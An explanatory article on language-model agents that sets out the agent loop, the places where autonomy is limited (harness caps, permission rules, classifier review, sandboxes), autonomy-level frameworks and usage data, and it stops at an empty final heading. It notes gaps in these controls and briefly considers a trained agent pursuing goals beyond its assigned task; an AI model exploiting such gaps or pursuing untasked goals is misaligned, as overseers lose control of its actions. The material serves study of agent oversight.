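# Limits on the autonomy of deployed language model agents: persistent loops, learning and tool access

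## What is a language model agent, and where can its independence be limited?

A language model agent is a language model run by software that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, are the most familiar kind. They read and edit a programmer's files and run the resulting code. Other agents browse the web, file expense claims or answer customers' emails. A model by itself can only turn text into more text, so it needs the surrounding software, which engineers call the harness (or scaffold), to carry out these actions.

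In the 2022 ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues had a model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a search. In 2023, Schick and colleagues trained a model, Toolformer, to insert calls to tools such as a calculator into its own text. In spring 2023, hobbyists began to run open-ended loops with programs such as AutoGPT. According to *SkVM* (2026), a paper on agent skills, current agents still work in a ReAct loop.

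How independently a language model agent acts depends partly on what the model can do and partly on the limits people build around it. Telling the two apart requires some knowledge of how the agent works.

### One call to the model

Suppose three automated tests fail in a programmer's project, which includes a file called auth.ts that handles logins. Without an agent, the programmer pastes the file and the error messages into a chat window and asks for a fix. Software converts that text into tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the sequence, and repeats until the answer is complete. *How coding agents work*, by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, gives the example of "the cat sat on the", which a model will almost certainly continue with "mat". The software then turns the new tokens back into text. The result may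 be a corrected version of auth.ts or may only look like one, so the programmer still has to copy it into the project and run the tests to find out.

The calculation uses the model's weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. These weights are frozen while the model is in use, so a conversation with one programmer does not change the model that answers the next one. The model also retains nothing between calls from the same programmer. Willison calls models stateless because every prompt starts from "the same blank slate". A chatbot seems to remember the start of a conversation only because its software saves the transcript and resends all of it with each new message.

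That transcript must fit in the context window. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account, defines the window as the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran Claude models with windows of 200,000 tokens and OpenAI's models with 272,000, very roughly 150,000 and 200,000 English words. Many software projects are larger than that. Material outside the window has no effect on the answer unless a person or program supplies it again.

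### Putting the call in a loop

With an agent, the user no longer has to copy and paste. The harness lists the available tools, which are functions it can run, in the text it sends to the model. Bolin prints the entry for Codex's shell tool, which runs commands on the user's computer. The entry has a name, a one-line description, and fields for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. To use the tool, the model writes a request in that format, known as a tool call. It might request `npm test`, the command that starts the project's tests. Nothing happens on the computer until the harness picks the request out of the model's output and runs the command. The harness then adds the result to the transcript and calls the model again.

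The whole loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = read(instructions, tool list, saved notes, user's request)
repeat:
    reply = call_model(history)
    append reply to history
    if reply has no tool call: return reply to the user
    if the turn limit or budget has run out: stop
    result = execute(reply.tool_call), if permissions allow it
    append result to history
```

Anthropic follows the login example through this loop in its documentation for developers. The user types one sentence, "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". On the first pass the model requests `npm test`, and the output shows three failures. On the second it requests the contents of auth.ts and of the test file. On the third it requests an edit to auth.ts and another run of the tests, which now pass. On the fourth pass the reply contains only text, a sentence reporting the fix, and the loop ends there.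 Anthropic calls each pass a turn. (OpenAI uses the same word for the entire stretch from request to final answer, which causes some confusion.)

Those eight lines contain nothing specific to logins or tests. A developer could instead have written a fixed script that runs the tests, sends the failures to a model, applies its patch and runs the tests again. Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, calls that older arrangement a workflow. The developer of a workflow writes the sequence of steps, whereas an agent harness lets the model choose its own steps under conditions the developer sets. The same loop can therefore be used for very different jobs. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) finds Codex's core loop in the vast majority of popular agents, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) uses it to drive robots, with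 the same rule that a reply without a tool call ends the task.

The loop is persistent because it continues without a new human request at each step. It is also inefficient, because a stateless model needs the full history on every pass. If each pass adds about *k* tokens, then *n* passes send about *k*(1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *kn*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, so a run twice as long sends about four times as much text. Providers reduce the computation required by reusing earlier work for the unchanged beginning of the transcript. Bolin writes that the computation needed to run the model then grows linearly.

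### What counts as an agent

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines a large language model (LLM) agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The definition includes a goal because a goal implies a stopping condition. Willison considered adding that a user sets the goal but left this out because one model can already set a goal for another.

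People agree less on a definition than the post's title suggests. Willison had earlier collected 211 definitions from readers, which fell into 13 groups, and a year later Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still found no standard one. They compare OpenAI's definition of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf" with Anthropic's, which rests on the model directing its own process and tool use. Definitions differ mainly because people use the word for different purposes. Engineers need to name a mechanism, companies selling a product describe what the customer gets, and researchers comparing systems often prefer a scale on which a program can be more or less of an agent. Willison's definition has an advantage for questions about independence because it does not require an agent to be independent. A system that asks permission at every step hardly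 counts as an agent under OpenAI's wording but plainly does under Willison's, which leaves open how much the agent does alone.

Willison does not count memory as a separate requirement for an agent, though some people would. He argues that the loop's transcript already serves as short-term memory and that long-term memory is best built as extra tools. When the transcript nears the size of the context window, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, and advises putting lasting rules in a file, CLAUDE.md, which the harness sends again with every request.

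An agent with a tool for writing files can keep its own notes in the same way. After fixing the login tests, it might save a note that they fail unless a local database is running. A new session a month later starts from the same frozen weights, but the harness loads the note, and the model's first request may be to start the database. This use of external memory is the simplest form of continual learning, which is a lasting change in a system's behaviour from experience during use. As Liu points out, people can review such files and edit them to change the agent's behaviour without retraining the model.

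### Capability, autonomy and agency

An agent's capability, autonomy and agency can vary separately, though people often confuse them. Capability is what a model can do reliably when nothing in its setting prevents it. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat good performance on benchmarks (standardised sets of tasks) as a sign of capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. They recognise that many would deny that software has intentions, and use the word loosely for whatever prompts the action. In practice, an agent's tools largely determine its agency, so one can think of agency as the range of actions available to the agent.

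An agent's autonomy is distinct from its agency. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has higher agency and lower autonomy.

The login agent's autonomy and agency can vary separately, without any change to its model. If it could only read files, but ran every night by itself and reported which tests look fragile, it would have a good deal of autonomy but little agency. It would have a lot of agency but little autonomy if it could edit files, run any command and publish code, but needed approval before each step. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision, separate from capability, and they define five levels of it by the user's role, from operator to observer.

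They concede that capability influences autonomy. A developer can let a weak model run unattended for a week, but the user will get only failed attempts. Capability therefore limits how much autonomy is worth granting, though it doesn't determine how much anyone grants.

Capability is also harder to attribute to the model alone than the definition suggests. Liu cites a result in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, solved 48.1% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark when it answered once and 95.1% when it ran in an iterative loop. Its successor, GPT-4, scored lower than 95.1% when it answered once. The models are old and the problems short, so the size of the gain is weak evidence about current systems. But GPT-3.5 improved with no change to its weights, so an apparent inability can come from a missing tool or a poor loop. Testing a model in only one harness cannot rule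 that out.

### Five places where a limit can sit

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and treats each as a source of capability and a point of oversight. Liu counts eight layers. For finding out who chose a limit, it is more useful to distinguish five parts, each of which can stop the login agent: what the model can do, how its developer trained it to behave, the harness, the permissions and credentials, and the user's settings.

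One limit on an agent's independence is the model's ability. The three failures might come from two parts of the program that each work correctly alone but conflict when they run together. A model that cannot trace such a fault will edit auth.ts, run the tests, get the same three failures and edit again until something else ends the run. Nobody set this limit deliberately, and giving the agent more permissions won't remove it, though better tools sometimes will.

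Training can limit an agent's independence by changing what the model chooses to do. Suppose a comment in auth.ts contradicts one of the tests, so either the code or the test could be wrong. The model may well be able to make the test pass by changing either one. Anthropic writes that it constructs ambiguous situations like this during training and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. When the trained model asks the programmer which version is right, its reply contains no tool call, so the loop ends normally and control returns to the programmer.

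Anthropic cites usage data as evidence that this training works. On complex tasks, Claude checks in about twice as often as on simple ones, while users interrupt it only slightly more often. The data come from the company's own product, and without a comparison model that lacked the training, they can't show how much of the difference the training caused. Even if the training works, it only makes Claude more likely to check in, and no code guarantees that it will.

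Limits in the harness are ordinary software, so they apply regardless of what the model writes. Anthropic lets developers cap the number of turns and the amount spent, and notes that a cap of two turns would have stopped the login agent before it edited anything. The cost of a reply is known only after it arrives, so a run can exceed its budget by the cost of one reply, plus whatever any helper agents spend before they stop. Both caps are optional, and without them the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools. That is harmless when the task is to fix three failing tests, but a request like "improve this codebase" can run for a very long time. Liu reports that every harness in his review limits the number of passes, but Anthropic's documentation suggests that Claude Code, at least, has such a limit only if a developer sets it.

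Permissions and credentials determine which of the model's requests become actions. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code the harness, not the model, enforces the permission rules. A prompt instruction such as "don't publish anything" influences what the model attempts, but a rule denying the publishing command stops the harness from running it. Deny rules take precedence over rules that ask the user for approval, which take precedence over allow rules. The loop continues after a refusal. The harness returns the rejection as the result of the tool call, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

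A rule of this sort matches the text of a command, and Anthropic cautions that it is not a security boundary around the program that the command starts. Anthropic recommends a sandbox for that purpose, in which the operating system restricts the files and network addresses that a command can reach. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of source code, identifies three layers of permission checks in Claude Code (fixed patterns, a second model that rates the risk, and a dialog with the user) and four in Codex, the last of which is a sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers its own shell tool but not tools that a user connects from outside, which have to enforce their own limits.

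Withholding credentials limits an agent however good its work is. If the login agent has no password or key for the company's shared code store, its fix stays on the programmer's laptop.

The last place to limit an agent's independence is the user's settings. In Claude Code's manual mode, the request to run `npm test` brings up a description of the command and four options: yes, yes without asking again for this command, yes with a switch to automatic mode, and no. According to Anthropic, in automatic mode a second model, called a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. Another mode skips nearly all prompts, and Anthropic recommends it only for isolated machines. Recent versions start interactive sessions in automatic mode unless someone has configured them otherwise. Many users will never have decided how often the agent should ask them, so the developer's default sets the limit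 for them.

Controls in these places can also conflict. Anthropic trains its models to pause when a request is ambiguous, but automatic mode nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions. If a programmer switches to automatic mode to avoid approving `npm test` for the tenth time, the model may also not ask whether the code or the test was wrong.

An outside observer often cannot tell which limit stopped an agent. Suppose the programmer knows only that the agent read both files and stopped with three tests still failing. The agent may have reached a two-turn cap, paused because it was trained to, or failed to find the fault, or a colleague may have refused the edit. To find out which, someone has to check the log, or change one of these factors while keeping the others the same and run the agent again.

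## Are the limits on independent action chosen, or do models lack the ability?

Deployed agents usually act less independently than their tools would allow. Two common explanations are that developers and users have decided to supervise them, and that the agents fail too often without supervision.

Feng and colleagues view an agent's autonomy as a design choice. They hold that a developer can set it at any level without changing the model, its tools or its environment.

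According to the capability thesis, agents work under supervision because they fail without it. On this view, a developer who lifted every restriction would mostly get more failed or damaging runs, and would need a more capable model to get more done.

Both theses can be true at once. The design thesis is about which settings are available, and in that form it is hard to deny, since anyone who can edit the harness can add or delete an approval step. It leaves open how well the agent works at each setting. The important disagreement is over whether the restrictions or the model's lack of ability explain why an agent does less alone than its user would like.

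### One request at five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues illustrate their thesis with one agent and one request. The agent shares a computer with its user and can operate the graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The model and tools are the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

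At level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research and does much of it. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a browser, summarises a report on request, and completes lines of code when the user starts plotting a dataset. It may be able to plan the whole project, but it leaves that to the user.

A level 2 user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, and the user edits it directly and takes on part of the work, in this case the hypotheses and the data analysis. When the agent can't read an article because of a paywall, it reports the problem and the user decides to skip the article. The user can also take over any of the agent's work, for instance if the agent keeps repeating a search or cites papers that don't exist.

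At level 3, where the user is a consultant, the agent plans and does the work, and the user can comment but not take control. To postpone the quantitative analysis, the user has to ask the agent, which then rewrites its plan. The agent also asks the user which parts of the literature deserve closer reading and checks its references with them.

The level 4 user is an approver, whom the agent consults only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. The agent shows its plan but doesn't ask for an opinion. It asks for a password at a login screen and for a key when an analysis tool requires one. If the user has no key, it changes the analysis to avoid the tool. Before writing the report, it proposes a format and asks the user to approve or reject it, whereas a level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report.

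At level 5 the user is an observer. The agent produces the finished report, with code and figures, and works around any obstacle by itself. The user can read a log of its activity and shut it down, but cannot otherwise influence it. Feng and colleagues suspect that the risks of such agents outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make exceptions for closed environments, and for material so complex that a user's corrections would introduce errors.

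A developer could build all five versions around one model, so the example gives some support to the thesis that autonomy is a design choice. But nobody ran the five agents and compared their reports. The level 5 agent might have filled its report with invented references, which the user at level 2 was there to catch.

### A test between the two explanations

Researchers can test whether permissions or ability limit an agent by changing each separately and measuring the share of tasks the agent completes acceptably. The first test relaxes the permissions and keeps the same model. The second restores the original permissions and substitutes a more capable model. The limit was the permissions if only the first change raises the share, and the model's ability if only the second does. If neither change helps much alone but the two together raise the share greatly, the agent needed both.

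The agent that fixes login tests can illustrate all three results, depending on the task:

| Task | Relax the permission, keep the model | Improve the model, keep the permission | What limits the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a correct fix that a deny rule blocks | The tests pass | The rule still blocks the edit | Permission |
| Find a fault that arises between two parts of the program | The agent makes more wrong edits | The tests pass | Ability |
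| Publish fixes every night without review | Some faulty fixes reach customers | Good fixes stay on the laptop | Both |

So there is no single answer for agents in general, or even for one agent. The answer depends on the task.

In practice, *S* has to account for damage as well as completed tasks, because an agent with wider permissions may finish more work and also break more. If a developer has trained a model to ask before making a doubtful edit, relaxing the permission may change nothing, and the result will then look like inability, even though the developer chose it. Replacing the model doesn't resolve this, because a new model differs in both ability and training. The cleanest comparison would be between two versions of one model, with and without the training to ask, but usually only a developer can make it.

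Feng and colleagues propose a procedure, assisted evaluation, that resembles half of this test. An agent first attempts benchmark tasks with no help. If its accuracy falls below a chosen threshold, a person or another AI system gives it approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until it reaches the threshold. The least help it needs determines its level of autonomy. The procedure is laborious, since placing an agent at level 1 takes five rounds.

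The unassisted round also doesn't clearly support the view that developers choose these limits. A weak agent can fail it because it can't finish without help, and a strong agent can fail it because its developer makes it wait for approval. Both can get the same grade, although the first needs a better model and the second needs only a different setting.

### Restrictions that developers choose because models fail

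The clearest examples of a chosen limit come from organisations that rate capability and permission separately. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice at the oil company ExxonMobil. Each system gets a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5. A C1 system returns a result when someone calls it, a C3 system can complete tasks that people define, and a C5 system could run an entire operation. An A2 agent may only advise, while an A3 agent may act under supervision. At A4, people set the agent's goals and constraints but do not approve individual steps, and at A5 they set only policies.

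A system's capability level determines the highest autonomy level that reviewers will consider. If the risk at that level is unacceptable, they consider a lower one. They send a system back for redesign if it is too risky even at A1.

Two of the company's deployed systems run one autonomy level below their ceiling. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Zheng and colleagues rate it C4 because it can break a request such as "find and fix data gaps" into steps and coordinate several specialised agents to carry them out. They allow it only A3, so a person approves consequential actions. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems that depend on the data or waste a great deal of computing power.

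The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 unstructured field reports a year. It has a C3 rating but only gives advice (A2). A wrong decision about equipment is largely irreversible once the equipment is installed in a well, and there is no independent record to check the agent's answers against. The engineers often rely on tacit knowledge to interpret the reports.

As the design thesis predicts, these restrictions are deliberate, and Zheng and colleagues say that the company could relax them without reassessing what the systems can do. But the reasons for the restrictions are mostly about mistakes. The company limits the field-report system to giving advice, partly because a false statement by the model could be dangerous. In the data system, developers chose to limit each specialised agent's chain of reasoning to three or four steps because language models are less reliable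 over longer chains, so the capability thesis explains their choice.

The ratings also don't show how well the data system would perform at A4, even if it is "technically capable" of it. Zheng and colleagues assign capability levels by the kinds of behaviour a system exhibits, such as planning and using tools, rather than by how often it succeeds. A system can plan a long repair and still get it wrong one time in ten.

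If the model stopped making mistakes, it seems the developer would lift this kind of restriction for ExxonMobil's data system, where people can check the results and reverse the repairs. This is less clear for the field reports, because nobody could independently verify the model's answers, and the engineers would have no easy way of finding out that the mistakes had stopped.

Some restrictions would remain however capable models became. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a paper on regulated work, treats low autonomy in high-stakes settings as often intentional, because checkpoints let an organisation show who decided what. Data protection law may restrict which records an agent can read, and other rules may reserve certain decisions for people. Feng and colleagues note that a user may want to do part of a task to learn it. For example, a student may ask an agent for hints on an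 essay because they want to write it themselves.

Training a model to ask questions also involves both developer choice and model ability. The developer chooses to make the agent less autonomous at the moments when it pauses, but knowing when to pause is an ability, and it makes the agent safer to leave alone the rest of the time. An agent that asks about the one doubtful edit in fifty may therefore be given more independence than an agent that never asks.

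### How the frameworks define autonomy

Part of the dispute is over what "autonomy" means. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) defines it as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Its scale runs from A.0, where a system can act only as its principal (the person or group in charge) dictates, to A.5, where it can perform all tasks without oversight. Lassiter and Bent likewise define autonomy as a capacity to operate without external guidance.

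A definition like that makes it hard to rate a strong coding agent that needs approval for every command, because the agent can work alone but never does. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale doesn't settle the case, because some of its levels describe what a system can do and others also mention human oversight. They make a related distinction under efficacy, which is an agent's causal impact on its environment. An AI financial adviser that only recommends trades has much less efficacy than one that executes them, even if both use the same model. Their framework therefore covers the tools an agent has more clearly than the approvals it needs.

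*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), which predates most current agents, sets out six levels of autonomy, from "No AI" to "AI as an Agent". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) The paper pairs each level with a level of capability. Fully autonomous AI, for example, is likely to require a system that far surpasses most people. Morris and colleagues write that as capability improves, higher levels of autonomy are "unlocked, but not determined", so people can still choose a lower level. Someone teaching a person to drive, for instance, may want a car with no automation even after fully self-driving cars are common.

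They call a level "unlocked" if people could successfully deploy and adopt a system at that level. Anyone can still run a system above its unlocked level, as hobbyists did with AutoGPT.

Morris and colleagues use a different scale from Zheng and colleagues, but both treat capability as an upper limit on autonomy and let people choose how much to allow within it. *ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, explains that permitted autonomy needs its own rating because it depends on where the robot works and who is around it, whereas capability belongs to the machine. A robot allowed to run a warehouse alone would not automatically be allowed the same autonomy in a care home. Under the proposal, a robot must also complete more supervised hours and need fewer human interventions before it can move up a level.

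The maximum autonomy an agent's abilities allow depends on the task. Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can work autonomously on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues also allow a less capable system more freedom within a narrow scope, though this is hard to reconcile with their table of maximum levels. A single rating for an agent can therefore be too strict for its easy tasks and too lenient for its hard ones.

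### Anthropic's study of agents in use

The most detailed public evidence on how much autonomy agents exercise comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The company analysed millions of interactions from Claude Code and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to call Claude. It could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only individual tool calls in the API data.

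Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or the user interrupted it. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the duration that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned to work after the holidays.

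Anthropic also found that, among its own employees, Claude Code's success rate on the most difficult tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Among users generally, supervision changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action in advance, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

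In the company's analysis of why turns end, the most common reason Claude stopped by itself (35%) was to offer the user a choice between approaches. It stopped to get diagnostic information or test results in 21% of cases, to clarify a vague request in 13%, to ask for credentials or access in 12%, and to ask for approval in 11%. So less than a quarter of these stops were about something the agent lacked permission to do. When users interrupted, 32% did so to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% because Claude was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Those interruptions look more like failures of the agent, though missing context may be the user's fault.

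Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and found that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of runs with an irreversible action may be larger, because a run can include many calls. At the average rate, a hundred calls would include 0.8 irreversible actions, although some agents will take many and most will take none.

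A person took some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. If people restricted agents purely in proportion to the chance of failure, we would expect them to be more involved in complex tasks. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users, who supervise less closely, probably bring more of the complex tasks.

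### Do these figures show a deployment overhang?

Anthropic concludes that models can handle significantly more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". If the company is right, much of the limit on independent action comes from choice or habit, and agents could safely do more without better models.

Anthropic's main argument is that capability alone doesn't explain why the longest turns grew steadily. If it did, turn length should have jumped whenever a new model came out. Anthropic infers that other factors contributed, such as growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

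The smooth rise is a reasonable but not a strong argument against capability as the only cause, because it is compatible with a good deal of growth in capability. Users may take weeks to try harder tasks on a new model, which would spread a jump over time. Anthropic also improves the harness daily, and a better harness lets the agent do more even with the same model.

More importantly, the length of a turn doesn't show whether the work was good. An agent can run for 45 minutes because it is making progress, or because it is waiting for a slow program or repeating a failed repair. Anthropic acknowledges that duration is an imperfect proxy, since a more capable model may finish the same work sooner and helper agents can divide it up. Turn length fell after mid-January, when the models presumably did not become less capable, so it must depend heavily on who is using the product and for what.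 That supports Anthropic's view that capability isn't the only factor, but it also makes turn length a poor guide to how much autonomy models could handle.

The employees' results are better evidence in one respect, because they include a measure of success. But the models and the harness changed between August and December. Higher success with fewer interventions is what one would expect if the agent had become more capable and its users had responded sensibly. In terms of the test described earlier, *m* and *p* changed together, so their effects cannot be separated in these data.

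Anthropic also mentions an estimate by the research organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 completes tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted about 42 minutes, but Anthropic warns that the two figures measure different things. METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the turn length is the time the agent ran, and an agent may do five hours of human work much faster. A 50% success rate is also a strange standard for what a model can handle, since few people would leave an agent alone with their company's code if half its work failed.

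The growth in automatic approval is more promising evidence for an overhang, because people granted different amounts of autonomy to agents built on the same family of models. But Claude Code then asked for approval of each action by default, which recent versions don't, so some users may have been changing a setting that never suited them. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic doesn't compare the success rates of automatic and manual sessions.

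All of this evidence comes from a single company, Anthropic, which sells the product and has an interest in finding that customers could use it more freely. Claude itself classified the success, complexity, risk and human involvement of the interactions. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data by hand, although they validated the classifications against internal data where they could. They found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the figures for oversight are probably too high. Anthropic is open about most of these limitations. The study still supports the modest conclusion that something besides capability limits how independently agents act, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is between what agents can do independently and what they actually do.

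Anthropic or a large customer could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigns users of one model to manual or automatic approval, gives them comparable tasks, and counts both the successes and the damage. If automatic approval led to more finished work and no more harm, that would be an overhang in the full sense.

### Later data on who makes the decisions

In June, Anthropic published a further analysis, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. This time the company used a classifier to list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

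Claude took around 10 actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. The average was about eight when users made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the typical user seems to be between a collaborator and a consultant, although the classifier measured decisions rather than the ways the user could control Claude.

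Sessions with novices averaged about five actions per prompt, and sessions with experts about 12, where expertise means how well the user seemed to understand the particular task. Some of that difference arises because experts bring different work. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step up its five-point scale of expertise was associated with 9% more actions. Over the scale's four steps, that compounds to about 41% more actions, compared with 140% more in the raw averages.

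So users with similar models and similar tasks got different amounts of independent work from their agents. This comparison comes closer to holding the model fixed than anything in the February study, but it compares users by expertise, not by how much they allowed the agent to do. An expert may write a more precise request, which makes the model more likely to succeed and gives it more to do before it has to ask. After adjustment for similar factors, 28% to 33% of sessions with intermediate or more expert users succeeded by Anthropic's strictest measure, compared with 15% for novices.

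This suggests that "restricted" and "unable" don't cover every case, because an agent may fail at a task for a novice that the same model would complete for an expert with the same permissions. Similarly, in 2023 Morris and colleagues rated the pictures from DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, at an expert level but thought the system might be only "Competent" in practice, because most people couldn't write the prompts needed to get its best work. Some of the apparent overhang, or unused capability, may therefore reflect a shortage of users who can direct an agent well, and removing restrictions would do little for users who can't.

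The published data contain the least information about the most autonomous use of these agents. The June analysis leaves out sessions that run without a person present, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and the February figures for turn length come only from interactive sessions. Meanwhile, Claude Code and Codex have gained more ways to run unattended. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* lists background sessions, scheduled tasks and goal modes.

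### Do language models lack goals of their own?

A stronger version of the capability thesis is that language models have no goals, and that permission could not give them any. On this view, an agent might carry out instructions for days but would never act for itself.

The idea draws on the first stage of training, in which a base model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of human writing. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus proposed thinking of such a model as a simulator. Given the start of a text, it can continue in the voice of a scientist, a jealous lover or a rogue robot. These characters may have goals, but that doesn't mean the model has any. Similarly, the laws of physics have no goals, though they govern people who do.

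Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) develop this view in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* and credit Janus with the idea. They describe a chatbot as playing a character defined by its instructions and the conversation so far. They write that the underlying simulator "has no agency of its own" and no beliefs or preferences.

Shanahan and colleagues use the game of twenty questions to explain how a chatbot plays a character. A person playing the game picks an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot that claims to have picked an object typically hasn't. It gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones, and many objects may still fit at the end. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues think the chatbot's character is uncommitted in the same way, a range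 of possible roles that narrows as the conversation continues.

Even if that is right and the model has no fixed purpose to return to, it may still work as an independent agent, because a purpose can come from outside the model. Shanahan and colleagues note that the chatbot could settle on an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue. An agent's harness does much the same when it saves the user's request and the current plan and sends them with every call. The login agent can work towards making three tests pass without any desire for working software, as long as it keeps producing actions that fit a transcript containing that goal.

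Shanahan and colleagues also limit their claim to base models, and developers of agents train their models further. In reinforcement learning, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe it, a system acts, observes the result and receives a reward, and training pushes it towards actions that earn more reward over time. On a long task, a model might attempt a whole software repair, with dozens of tool calls, and get a reward only if the tests pass at the end. Training favours whatever behaviour leads to that result, including recovering from errors and trying another route, whether or not any human text contains such behaviour. Describing a model trained this way as merely continuing a document is much less natural.

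Scott Alexander included an early form of this reply in a January 2023 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He listed possible answers to whether simulators are dangerous, including the view that a pure simulator is harmless, but further training could make it reliably simulate an agent, and that agent could have bad goals of its own.

A defender of the role-play view can answer that the model still plays a character after reinforcement learning, and that training has only made one character, a persistent problem-solver, far more likely than the others. It is hard to think of an observation of the agent at work that would decide between these descriptions, but it is relevant whether the trained behaviour stays tied to the task in the transcript. If a model pursues the same result across unrelated tasks, or after the user has withdrawn the request, then saying it has a goal of its own begins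 to be justified. If it reliably stops pursuing the result when the instructions change, the role-play description still fits well.

The limits on a deployed agent depend only partly on whether the model has goals of its own. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play has real effects, for example through email, the difference between acting for oneself and playing someone who does becomes "a little moot". A model without goals can still send the email, but the lack of goals would affect whether it ever starts or extends a task that nobody gave it. A persistent loop gives it many more opportunities to do so than a single reply.

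## What changes when a model runs in a persistent loop?

In March 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a persistent loop. The user typed a goal, such as researching the market for a new product. The model divided the goal into tasks, searched the web, saved files and chose its next action. AutoGPT required approval before each action by default, but users could turn this off with a single option. Users commonly found that the agent repeated searches, lost track of what it had finished and ran up a bill without completing the job.

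AutoGPT was in effect a natural experiment on whether restrictions or lack of ability hold agents back. People removed the approval step, kept the same model and got little more finished work, which suggests that lack of ability was the limit. But the system's memory was weak too. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens, so a long run soon outgrew it, and AutoGPT had only crude ways of choosing which earlier material to retrieve.

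Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR later saw the same behavior in more controlled conditions. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* compares 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a newer model. The older model tended to repeat actions that had already failed, while the newer one was much better at adapting to its mistakes. Agents still struggled when a task gave them no clear feedback or when they had to seek out relevant information.

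The basic loop has hardly changed since AutoGPT, but models running in it can now complete much longer tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) summarises METR's estimates that GPT-4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 4 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could complete tasks that take about 12 hours. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus attributes much of the recent gain to code interpreters, verification and harnesses rather than to better models.

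ShellBench, a test of agents on everyday personal tasks, gives some evidence on how much the model and the harness (the software that runs it) each affect performance. Researchers ran several models in several harnesses, and the choice of model generally had the stronger effect, according to *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a UA.News summary of a TechCrunch report. But a good model can still score poorly in the wrong harness. One Meta model scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another.

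### How errors accumulate

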